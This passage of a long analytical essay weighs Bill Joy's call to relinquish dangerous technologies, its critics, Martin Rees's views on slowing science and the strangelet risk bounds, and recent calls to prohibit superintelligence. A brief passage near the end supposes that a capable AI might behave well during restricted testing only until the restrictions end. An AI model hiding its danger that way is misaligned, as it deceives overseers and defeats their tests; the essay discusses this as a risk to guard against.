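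Joy's case against shields begins with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the project, thought a very expensive local defence might let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a defence covering the whole country was nonsense. He suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but thought the same research would by then have produced weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with ballistic missiles.

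Drexler proposed an active nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. It would attack any dangerous replicator that escaped from a laboratory or that somebody released on purpose. Joy answered that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere.

He left the comparison there, but it can be carried further. An animal's immune system has to tell invaders from the animal's own cells, and when it fails it attacks the body. A planetary shield would face the same task. Bacteria, grasses and insects are all replicators, so the shield would have to distinguish a hostile artificial microbe from harmless natural ones, including kinds its designers had never seen. It would also have to operate nearly everywhere and be strong enough to destroy things that multiply quickly. A shield too weak to harm the biosphere would probably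 be too weak to stop a tough replicator. A mistake could also do more harm than an autoimmune disease, which may kill one animal but leaves others of its species alive, because there is only one biosphere.

This is a good reason to distrust Drexler's shield, but Joy extended the argument to robotics and genetic engineering. He wrote that shields against them faced "similar difficulties", that nobody could build them in the time available, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He gave no example for robots. As stated, the claim looks wrong for genetic engineering, because vaccines, quarantine and outbreak surveillance all defend against new diseases without threatening the biosphere if they fail. These defences may be inadequate, but that is a reason to improve them.

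The philosopher Max More drew the opposite conclusion in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, which promoted human enhancement through technology. He argued that open societies could defend themselves only if they had the most advanced knowledge. He wanted more work on nanotechnological defences, faster methods of decoding and disabling engineered pathogens, and more thought about how to limit a runaway superintelligent AI. Brown and Duguid pointed to computer networks, where the connections that spread viruses also spread the cures and help investigators trace the source. Such a defence consists of many small measures by many people, with no single system powerful enough to go disastrously wrong.

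### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

Joy discusses the atomic bomb at length in the essay to show how a project can outlive its purpose. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Shortly after Germany surrendered, some physicists suggested stopping. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to form, ought to know in advance that atomic weapons existed. Joy found this reason strange and suspected that momentum kept the project going, since the first test, Trinity, was almost ready.

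The physicists also went ahead despite a possible catastrophe. Edward Teller had calculated that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller later dismissed the danger altogether. Oppenheimer was still worried enough about the test to arrange for a possible evacuation of south-western New Mexico. Within a month of Trinity the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Joy quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's explanation that "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

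The first attempt at relinquishment began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer helped to write. It recommended that countries hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The American financier Bernard Baruch took a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but the United Nations never adopted it. Joy relied on the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch had doomed the plan by insisting on conventional sanctions against violators, and that Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver.

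Joy concluded that the world had quickly lost an opportunity. Rhodes's last remark undermines this reading, because if the Soviet Union would have refused any version, there was little opportunity to lose. Joy also conceded that the situation in 1945 was simpler than the one he was describing. Nuclear technology divided reasonably well into civil and military uses, and tests left radioactivity that instruments could measure. He wrote that the GNR technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", and their market was so large that he could hardly imagine confining the work to national laboratories.

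So relinquishment had failed in the easier case. The Extropy Institute critique emphasised this failure, arguing that if governments could not prevent the spread of a weapon as terrifying and as easy to detect as the atomic bomb, they had little hope of stopping every company and hidden group from working on GNR. Joy thought his own time had one advantage, because the makers of the bomb had believed they were racing an implacable enemy and nobody in 2000 had that excuse. He hoped that the end of the Cold War offered a chance to prevent an arms race. His hope depended on the great powers remaining on fairly good terms, and it did not address commercial rivalry, which he considered the main force behind the new technologies.

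### Biological weapons as a model

Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to abandon the development of biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. President Nixon announced it in 1969. Joy explained that these weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorist groups could easily duplicate them. A country that pursued them would therefore pay for research that armed its enemies, and would be safer not pursuing them. The abandonment then became part of international law through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

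This is the strongest part of Joy's case, because it does not depend on trust. If leading the research mainly makes imitation easy, the leader gains by stopping even when nobody else promises to stop. This counters Max More's warning that unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament, leaving responsible people without defences against people full of hatred. Joy's reasoning applies wherever invention is hard and copying is easy, which he thought was truer of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics than of any earlier technology.

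The United States gave up much less in 1969 than Joy was asking for. It kept its nuclear weapons and its research on defences against disease, and it lost no commercial industry. Giving up robotics or genetic engineering would mean giving up profits and medicines as well as weapons.

Joy wanted a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". He was right that experts had done a good deal of relevant work, but they had not produced a working regime that could be expanded. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a large secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection protocol, and the United States rejected their text in 2001.

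### Inspection, oaths and whistleblowers

Joy acknowledged that the difficulty of verifying a ban is proportional to the difficulty of telling the forbidden activity from a legitimate one. A laboratory developing a vaccine may keep the same virus strains and equipment as one trying to make the virus more dangerous. An inspector can count missiles, but to judge such a laboratory the inspector has to know what the researchers intend, or infer it from a close reading of their notebooks.

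Joy's remedy was openness. Inspectors would work in cyberspace as well as in physical laboratories, since designs and programs exist as files. Companies would resist because their designs are trade secrets, so Joy suggested new forms of intellectual property protection. He also expected tension with individual privacy and strong resistance to the loss of "freedom of action". He did not say who would employ the inspectors or what would happen to a country that refused them, although, by Rhodes's account, the Baruch Plan had failed over sanctions.

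The second part of Joy's remedy was for scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He cited Hans Bethe, one of the last senior survivors of the Manhattan Project, who fifty years after Hiroshima had asked all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy himself was working to make software more reliable, and he said he would have to stop if he ever came to believe that this made the world more dangerous, which he could imagine happening.

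Brown and Duguid thought individual refusal was weak compared with the threat. They expected more from institutions such as the US National Institutes of Health, which helped to monitor laboratories whose work posed an obvious risk. They also thought that laboratories competed and collaborated so much that their staff constantly watched one another's work. In 2010 the law professor John McGinnis listed some ways an oath could fail: governments might pressure scientists, profits might tempt them, they might not foresee which research would do harm, or they might disagree with Joy.

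Joy grouped refusing with reporting without remarking on an important difference between them. Refusal works only if everyone with the necessary skill refuses, whereas reporting works if a single colleague speaks up. A duty to report could therefore be quite effective against a company or government programme with hundreds of employees, but useless against the solitary expert whom Joy feared most.

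An inspection regime strict enough to find that solitary expert would have to look into many private lives. Brown and Duguid warned that people who overestimated a new danger might come to see civil liberties as an expendable luxury. They recalled that Malthus's calculations had helped justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

### How much to give up

Joy never listed the technologies he wanted people to relinquish. He wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" and "certain GNR technologies", and he thought that golden rice, a crop genetically engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He would also have accepted less than the abolition of nuclear weapons as a start, since he thought that reducing the world's stock to 100 would remove the danger of extinction. He said that people would understand what they should relinquish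 once they agreed, as a species, on what they wanted and where they were going. The scope of the ban therefore depended on an agreement that nobody had reached and that Joy did not know how to reach. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile written six months after the essay, Dixon (2000) found that Joy offered little practical help beyond the proposal itself.

Critics often read Joy's proposal in its broadest sense. The Extropy Institute critique took him to be calling for an end to genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and all associated fields, and objected on behalf of people who were regaining their hearing or sight through implants. Joy's wording does not support so broad a ban, but he gave readers no way to rule it out.

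Kurzweil proposed a narrower version called fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only particular dangerous capabilities. For example, they might agree never to build physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment, but continue to develop nanotechnology for medicine and manufacturing. Max More accepted this for developers willing to follow it, and mentioned two technical measures with a similar aim. Drexler had long recommended nanomachines that stop working without some essential ingredient that is rare in nature. Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which replicating machines lack complete instructions and depend on a transmitter that their operators control. But the least cautious developers would ignore all these restraints, so More concluded that careful societies should speed up their research to stay ahead of them.

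Joy and Kurzweil both wanted to give up some things and keep others, but they differed over what to restrict. Kurzweil's version forbids certain products and allows the knowledge needed to make them to remain public. Joy wanted to limit the search for the knowledge itself. His second premise required this, because an agreement among manufacturers will not stop someone who can cause a disaster with knowledge alone. The choice between the two versions depends on whether that premise is true. If building a dangerous replicator also takes a large laboratory and years of skilled work, regulators can apply Kurzweil's restriction to that work, and Joy's is needlessly broad.

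The critics also accused Joy of ignoring what people would lose through relinquishment. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell the millions of people with cancer that bioengineered treatments were cancelled because of possible misuse. More compared Joy to Pascal, who argued that belief in God was a good bet because it required little sacrifice and might earn an infinite reward. More thought Joy had biased the comparison in the same way, by weighing human extinction against a loss that he made look small. More added that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the improvement of human beings above mere survival. Evidence about risks could not settle that disagreement.

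The title of Messerly's (2003) critique of Joy's "pessimistic futurism", *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*, welcomes the prospect that Joy dreaded. Anyone who feels as the title suggests has no good reason to want relinquishment, so it hardly matters to them whether an inspector could enforce it. Joy's six steps assume that replacement by machines would be a loss. He defended this assumption briefly, by saying that humanity might well disappear as people moved into the machines, and otherwise took for granted that his readers shared it.

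Joy answered the complaint about cost by arguing that people need less than they think. He wrote that there is a limit to material needs, and that some knowledge is "too dangerous and is best forgone". He borrowed from the French writer Jacques Attali the idea that societies have pursued different utopias, including eternity, liberty and equality, and he preferred another, fraternity, to Kurzweil's near immortality. This argument may persuade healthy readers to do without a longer life, but it does little for those who are sick.

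The novelist Robert Sawyer took that objection seriously and judged the three technologies separately. In The Globe and Mail (2000), he agreed with Joy that thinking computers threatened humanity's survival and that people could, and perhaps should, put on the brakes. He saw no reason why machines more intelligent than people would want to be their slaves. But he found it unconscionable to tell a boy with leukaemia that genetic research would stop, and he thought nanotechnology could end poverty. He believed the proper aim was to improve the human condition, and that silicon minds would not share that aim.

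Two of Sawyer's remarks make his division harder to maintain. He thought that consciousness might arise in a complex system built for some other purpose, such as the World Wide Web. If so, a ban on artificial intelligence research would not prevent the danger. He also observed that nobody could keep nanotechnology from the masses, because a thief would need to smuggle only one microscopic machine out of the laboratory. He counted this as good news for the poor, but it is equally a reason for Joy's alarm. When he republished the piece, in *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, Sawyer (2015) still regarded conscious AI as a potential threat to human existence, though by no means a certain one.

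### Joy's later views

According to Dixon, Joy spoke in public about the essay at least once a week for some months after it appeared. By December 2003 he had left Sun, and Reiss (2003) asked him in a *Wired* interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, whether he had changed his mind. Joy said he stood by everything he had written. He thought very few of the criticisms were well considered, and the most interesting ones were about what to do. He said he had left solutions out of the essay because they would have made it less striking, and had published a short list of suggestions soon afterwards in the *Washington Post*.

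He had also written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he considered unnecessary after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was about remedies, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them. He had called relinquishment the only realistic alternative, but after more than three years of work he still had no account of it that he was willing to publish.

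The essay had called in 2000 for verification on an unprecedented scale, but in 2003 Joy told Reiss that he was not asking the government to do it, because centralised strategies did not work. His example was Total Information Awareness, an American programme of mass data surveillance. He said scientists would have to police themselves, with a Hippocratic oath and encouragement from international bodies such as Pugwash, the conferences on arms control that scientists had held since 1957. Asked what would make scientists accept this, he said "catastrophe" would.

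Joy's move toward self-policing without inspectors is understandable, because he now feared a police state as well as a plague. He argued that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. Relinquishment would remove the need for surveillance. But self-policing depends on the goodwill of everyone involved, and the essay had started from the danger posed by people without it.

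Joy's most surprising remark was that "these technologies won't stop themselves", so people had to do all they could to give "the good guys a head start". *Bill Joy today*, a short notice of the interview from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, approved of the line. Max More might have approved too, since he had argued against Joy in 2000 that responsible people should have a head start. A head start makes sense only if development continues. Joy may have meant a head start in preparing for epidemics, which he mentioned next. Even so, he was now relying on defence, which he had dismissed three years earlier as undesirable or unachievable.

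Joy answered the complaint about costs more directly than before. He told Reiss that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine, and that helping the world's poor did not require much economic growth. Asked why investors kept putting money into the fields that worried him, he replied that they did not have to pay if something went wrong.

### The calls of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Their proposal was narrower than Joy's because it left genetics, nanotechnology and ordinary AI alone, much as Sawyer had wanted in 2000. Unlike Joy, they named the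 conditions for ending the prohibition and gave the public a say in that decision. Joy had wanted humanity to decide together what to relinquish, but he described no evidence that would let anyone resume the work. Because proof of safety would help to lift it, the 2025 prohibition is closer to precaution than to relinquishment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for an international treaty to gather the most advanced computer chips in places where observers from several countries could monitor them. Joy proposed no equivalent, because he believed that GNR would need no rare materials or large facilities. The most capable AI systems have so far needed scarce chips and very large data centres. In this respect AI is more like the nuclear technology of 1945, which Joy thought the easier case, than the robotics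 he imagined.

The resemblance might not last, since better methods could let developers build the same system with fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also wanted to make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Joy had proposed the same kind of remedy, a limit on the pursuit of certain knowledge, and it faces the same difficulty, because ideas are much harder to monitor than chips.

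People who call in 2026 for slower development of superintelligence want more time, which Joy did not ask for in his 2000 essay. Under a slowdown, the technology would still arrive, and the benefit would depend on what people did in the meantime. Joy wrote as though time had nearly run out and the only decision left was whether to go on. By 2003 he sounded more like the advocates of a slower pace. When Reiss objected that his views left little room for progress, Joy asked, "What are we in such a hurry for?"

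## Slowing science and proving safety first: Rees's response to extreme risks

Rees titled one chapter of his book "Slowing science down?" and a later one "Extreme risks: a Pascalian wager". The first concerns research that somebody might misuse or mishandle, and the second concerns experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth even if everyone involved took care. Rees favoured slowing some research but doubted that any government could do so worldwide. He thought scientists should establish that the most extreme experiments were safe before starting them.

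### What the even odds cover

Rees's publishers made his odds sound worse than they were. In his conclusion, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Scientists*, he gave "our present civilisation on Earth" no better than a 50-50 chance of lasting the century. He meant a setback on the scale of nuclear war, not extinction. The American publisher's description of the book presented this as the odds that "our species" would survive. The British edition had the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers.

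If the risk is the same every year from 2003 to 2100, Rees's 50-50 estimate comes to about 0.7 percent a year, or 1 in 140. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) expected an asteroid big enough for a global catastrophe about once in ten million years. He put the yearly risk of thermonuclear destruction during the Cold War at about 10,000 times that, or roughly 1 in 1,000, so he must have thought the new century about seven times as dangerous. Yet he also quoted President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of disaster at one stage of the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. One such crisis would carry more risk than several decades at 1 in 1,000. These figures can't all be right, and Turney was fair to call the 50-50 estimate "pretty much guesswork".

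Rees's reasons for pessimism were more definite than his numerical estimate. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article published just before the book, he imagined a doomsday machine with millions of independent fingers on its button, so that one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everybody. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in a given year, the chance that somebody would press it that year would be about 63 percent.

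Rees thought this situation might be too unstable ever to come about, like a very tall house of cards. Long before then, he expected millions of people to be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. An attack would not need an organised network, only a "fanatic or weirdo" with the outlook of someone who designs computer viruses. The media would amplify each attack, people would know that nobody could prevent the next, and society might gradually decay. His even odds therefore include a slow decline as well as a single disaster.

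Intelligent machines play almost no part in this argument. Rees did not divide his 50 percent among its causes. The article mentions engineered viruses, drugs that alter character, and "bio" or "cyber" threats from embittered loners, but not superintelligence. Its only advanced machines are "exotic machines" that might help spread life from Earth across the galaxy, a possibility Rees counted as a hope. A year later he still thought machines that design better machines were probably science fiction, so leaving them out would have changed his odds very little.

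*On the Future by Rees*, a critique by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes Rees as saying that in 2003 he put the chance of a million deaths from biological error or terror by 2020 at 50 percent. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet $200 against him. Hanson called the estimate "crazy huge" and saw little evidence that individuals and small groups were doing more harm than before. COVID-19 had killed well over a million people by the end of 2020, but scientists still dispute whether the virus reached people from animals or from a laboratory, so it is unclear whether the pandemic counts as biological error.

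Tickell, a British diplomat who wrote on the environment, doubted the larger forecast because so many earlier prophets of doom had been wrong. He had more faith than Rees in human ingenuity, "at least once the problems are recognised". The environmental problems he had most in mind are easier to recognise, although he thought a catastrophe or two might be necessary before governments took radical action on them. An engineered virus might kill millions of people before anyone recognised the problem.

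### Asilomar and the limits of restraint

Rees took his precedent for slowing science from biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. Early in 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments.

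In 2014, Rees thought the biologists had perhaps been over-cautious, but he called their moratorium an encouraging precedent. He said it would be hard to repeat because the research community had become far larger and more international, and commercial pressure had grown. Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006) summarised a newspaper article in which he had raised the same doubt and discussed a Hippocratic oath for scientists, as Joy had. A voluntary moratorium works best when the people able to do the work know one another and care what their colleagues think. Berg could reach most of the relevant researchers with a published letter.

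Withholding money is a stronger way to slow research than asking scientists to hold back, but a government can withhold only its own money. In 2012 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands showed that it was surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding such "gain of function" experiments. Rees explained that the government feared the experiments could help terrorists or lead to an accident in a laboratory with poor containment.

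Rees gave an example of this from AI in *Curtains For Us All?* (Rees, 2017). He recalled that a report by the scientist James Lighthill, which said AI would never work, ended the field's funding in Britain and "completely killed off" AI research there. This happened because Lighthill thought the field was useless, and danger had nothing to do with it. By 2017 large companies were funding the work, and Rees expected it to develop fast whatever any government thought of its prospects.

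Rees's book also recommended worldwide regulation of some kinds of research and limits on open access to it, according to an encyclopedia summary. The Dutch and Wisconsin teams later came under pressure to leave some details of their influenza work unpublished. Limiting access goes less far than Joy's limit on the search for knowledge, because it applies to results that researchers already have. Turney reported that Rees, unlike Joy in 2003, also asked readers to tolerate the kind of surveillance that only police states had imposed before.

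Rees knew Joy's proposal when he wrote the book. A hostile Fourmilab review complained that he introduced Joy respectfully, as a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, but dismissed Freeman Dyson as a "futurist". Still, Rees gave Vision two reasons that count against anything as broad as relinquishment. First, scientists cannot predict how people will apply a discovery, and the same discovery has good and bad uses, so people cannot avoid the risks without losing benefits they want. Second, even if governments agreed to ban an application, enforcing the ban worldwide would be very hard. He later compared such bans to the drug laws and concluded, "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." Vinge had made much the same point about automation in 1993.

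Rees therefore recommended worldwide regulation but doubted that anyone could enforce it worldwide. These positions are compatible if regulation is meant to gain time. Suppose a ban stopped nine in ten of the million people in the earlier example. The chance of disaster in any one year would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent, but the chance over ten years would still be 63 percent. Such a ban would not remove the danger, but it is worth having if people use the delay to develop vaccines or, as Rees also hoped, to reduce the number of people who want to do harm.

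Turney complained that the book offered few solutions apart from surveillance and narrowing the gap between rich and poor. Tickell thought that strict risk assessment of scientists' work "would scarcely be practical in any but a few cases". It is practical for particle accelerators, which are enormous, very expensive and dependent on public money, so a government can easily find one and refuse to let it run.

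### How a strangelet might destroy the Earth

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes heavy nuclei such as gold together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, according to Scientific American, a published exchange of letters raised fears that it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that possibility in his reply, but suggested that the collisions might produce a new form of matter called strangelets. Newspapers reported the story, and Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked a team of physicists to review the danger.

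Physicists had faced similar fears before. Kapusta (2008) recounts in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that the FBI put some physicists on its watch list for the Unabomber, Kaczynski, after they wrote a 1993 article about experiments at the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley.

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain a third kind, the strange quark. Parson sets out what would have to happen for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. First, the collision must produce a strangelet that is stable, although physicists have never observed stable strange matter. Second, the strangelet must have a negative electric charge. Ordinary nuclei are positive, so they would repel a positive strangelet and attract a negative one. Third, the strangelet must fuse with a nucleus it meets and convert some of its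 matter, making a larger strangelet. Finally, it must remain stable and negative as it grows.

If all this happened, the reaction would continue until no matter was left within reach. Gresham College's *Could we destroy the Universe?* describes a strangelet growing so heavy that it sinks to the centre of the Earth and consumes the planet from inside. This would leave a hyperdense sphere roughly 100 metres across, which Parson says would immediately explode like a supernova. The catastrophe requires all of these conditions, and most experts thought each one highly unlikely.

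### The probability bounds

Theory alone could not exclude the disaster, so the review teams at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have been hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for more than four billion years. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

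In 1983 Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had applied this argument to another imagined accident, in which an accelerator tips empty space into a different state and the change spreads outward, destroying everything it reaches. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been colliding at much higher energies throughout the history of the universe without causing such a change.

The Moon's survival puts an upper bound on the risk. Suppose the Moon has been through as many relevant collisions as a collider would produce in N years, and the chance of disaster in each of those years is p. The Moon's chance of surviving them all is then about e^(−pN). If p were 3/N, this would be only 5 percent, so the Moon's survival is good evidence that p is no larger than 3/N. But p could be far smaller, or zero, and nobody on the review teams claimed that disaster was as likely as the bound.

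According to Parson, the CERN team's bound was 1 in 500 million a year and the Brookhaven team's was 1 in 500,000 a year. Under different assumptions, the Brookhaven team also gave bounds of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion, which differ by a factor of ten million.

The assumptions matter so much partly because colliders and cosmic rays could produce strangelets at different speeds. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws its debris forward at great speed, so a fragile strangelet might break up before starting a chain reaction. The more fragile strangelets are, the weaker the Moon's survival is as evidence that colliders are safe.

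The Geological Society gives the CERN result as less than 20 chances in a billion over the collider's lifetime, which matches Parson's yearly figure of 1 in 500 million if the collider runs for ten years. The CERN physicists called this "a safe and stringent upper bound", but some critics found it far from acceptable. With six billion people alive at the time, a yearly chance of 1 in 500 million of killing everyone is equivalent to 12 expected deaths a year, and a chance of 1 in 500,000 is equivalent to 12,000. The Geological Society compared the CERN figure with Britain's limits on the danger from nuclear waste, which it expressed as about five deaths a year.

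The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it first appears. If the Moon had turned into strange matter and exploded, nobody would be here to notice, so people will always find that their own Moon has survived. Discover reports that this kind of reassurance did not convince the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who made their own calculation. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most planets that lasted long enough to have observers would have formed early in the history of the universe. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Evidence from distant stars also avoids the problem, because astronomers could see a star explode and survive.

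Brookhaven started the collider in June 2000. That November the physicist Jes Madsen published calculations indicating that strangelets of the relevant sizes would be positively charged, so ordinary nuclei would repel them. This was probably the most reassuring result, but it came too late to inform the decision to start the collider.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Rees considered how unlikely a disaster of this kind should be before physicists go ahead. He said in 2014 that some people would be satisfied with odds of 10 million to one against, because a devastating asteroid impact in the next year is more likely than that. Others might want longer odds. If an experiment threatened the whole Earth, he thought the public might rightly demand a probability below one in a billion or even one in a trillion.

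Brookhaven's main bound of 1 in 500,000 is 20 times higher than the 1 in 10 million that would satisfy less demanding people. The CERN bound is 50 times lower than 1 in 10 million, but still twice the stricter limit of one in a billion. Neither review could have met that limit with cosmic-ray evidence alone. Rees still thought the physicists had offered adequate reassurance, and he counted his own argument about cosmic rays as part of it, so he can't have been treating one in a billion as a rule for every experiment.

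Rees doubted that anyone could honestly state a tiny probability of disaster for experiments that put matter under unprecedented conditions. People can give enormous odds against rolling a hundred sixes in a row because they understand dice, but nobody understands matter under such conditions nearly so well. Rees said he would be uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that there was less than a one-in-a-billion chance he was wrong. A theory may give a probability of one in a trillion, but the chance that the theory itself is mistaken is likely to be far greater.

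Rees did not accept the reasoning suggested by the title "a Pascalian wager". By analogy with Pascal's bet on God, it holds that a possible end of the world outweighs any benefit of an experiment. He imagined a congressman asking whether the same experiment might reveal a new source of energy for the world, and said he would give high odds against that too. The choice then depends on which of two very unlikely outcomes is more likely. He thought that undiluted precaution had a "hidden cost of saying no", which is close to Max More's objection to Joy.

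In practice, the physicists decided for everyone. Marburger chose the reviewers, who were physicists themselves and included Wilczek. Few other people could have estimated the probability, but physicists were less suited to deciding whether it was acceptable, because they gain more from a new collider than most people do and lose no more than anyone else if the Earth is destroyed. Rees later said that scientists should keep assessing a risk separate from deciding what to do about it, and that on ethical questions they speak as citizens, with no special authority.

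Rees wondered what odds European citizens would have accepted during the Cold War if their leaders had asked for their informed consent to nuclear deterrence. He would not have accepted a one-in-six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions, even if the alternative was certain Soviet domination of Western Europe. Other people would have chosen differently, and no single decision about the whole Earth can satisfy both.

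Future generations cannot consent to anything. Rees used the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between the death of 90 percent of humanity and the death of everyone. The second disaster is only slightly worse if one counts just the deaths, but incomparably worse if one also counts the people who would never be born. Rees leaned toward the latter view. He called for wide public debate on such choices but did not propose an institution with the authority to approve or reject them.

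### Applying the rule to AI

The strangelet review succeeded, as far as it did, because something like the experiment had already happened in nature. Rees advised precaution with experiments that create conditions "with no precedent even in the cosmos", and building a superintelligent machine would create such conditions. The nearest precedent is the appearance of human beings among less intelligent animals, which, as Posner's chimpanzee comparison suggests, is not reassuring.

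The strangelet danger can also be described more precisely than the danger from machines. It requires a short series of physical events, and Madsen could rule out one of them by calculating an electric charge. The routes to disaster with machines depend on what goals a machine has, how much it can do and how far people rely on it, and ruling out one route leaves the others possible. Tests on weaker machines help, but they are like running a collider at low energy, since a machine might be harmless only because it is not yet able to do harm.

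Builders cannot prove a superintelligence safe to the standard of one in a billion, so a rule requiring that proof before they build one would work as a ban, though its supporters might sincerely describe it as a precaution. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence would likewise become a permanent ban if scientists could never reach the consensus it requires.

Asilomar may be a better model for AI than the collider. The biologists allowed research without proof that recombinant DNA was safe, but they graded experiments by estimated danger, required containment to match, and let the rules change with experience. AI developers could likewise test each more capable system under restrictions before giving it more freedom. This approach depends on small failures coming before large ones. Unlike bacteria, a machine intelligent enough to understand the test might hide how dangerous it was by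 behaving well only until the restrictions ended.

Saying no to AI would also mean giving up more. The collider's main benefit was knowledge, and Rees thought it very unlikely to lead to a new energy source. Many people expect large practical benefits from AI, including medical ones, so the lost benefits that he weighed against precaution are much larger. But the probability of disaster is also much harder to bound, and the comparison Rees recommended gives no clear answer when neither the benefits nor the risk can be reliably estimated.

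### Rees on AI after 2003

Rees became more interested in intelligent machines as the technology improved. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Rees said the centre would assess which alleged risks are pure science fiction and which might become real, look for ways to withstand the credible ones, and warn against technologies that could run out of control. He thought the stakes were so high that the researchers' work would be worthwhile even if it cut the probability of catastrophe by only one in a million.

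In the 2014 lecture Rees did not take a side on whether AI needed guidelines for responsible innovation. He reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind thought the field already needed them, and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such concerns misguided. A year later Rees wrote that "many of us" thought guidelines necessary, which put him on the side of Russell and Hassabis.

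Rees gave his fullest account of what the guidelines should do in the 2017 talk. He said it was not premature to think about regulating AI, and compared the field with gene editing, where researchers had long accepted that somebody must make and enforce rules. He said developers should try to stop programs from getting loose in the Internet of Things, the network of connected everyday devices. They should also think about the order in which advances arrive, since the danger may depend on it. For instance, people would be much safer if a reliable way to restrain a powerful machine came before the machine itself. Rees admitted that commercial pressure would make any preferred order hard to enforce.

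Rees returned to accelerators in *On the Future* (2018). News reports, including Computing's *Particle accelerators could turn the Earth into a 'hyperdense sphere'*, presented the book's passage on strangelets as a warning. In Live Science's *No, Particle Accelerators Will Not Destroy the Planet, But Humans Might*, Rees said that the probability of such a disaster was very low and that people had "quite rightly thought about this question before they did the experiments". His position on the collider had hardly changed since 2003.

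The book's discussion of AI focused on nearer problems. Rees wrote that people who receive a prison sentence or a poor credit rating from an algorithm should be able to learn the reasons and contest them, even if the machine makes better decisions on average. Hanson replied that credit ratings and many medical decisions already depend on procedures that patients and borrowers cannot inspect. The problem is therefore older than AI, but its age is not a good reason to accept more such decisions.

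Rees also asked in the book why people should not welcome the future dominance of conscious machines. If the machines were "zombies", with no experience, he thought a future belonging to them would seem bleak. Hanson objected that many people would reject the machines' dominance in either case, and that Rees had not offered them an argument. But Rees did not want the change to happen quickly on Earth. He expected it to go fastest among settlers on Mars, beyond the reach of regulators.

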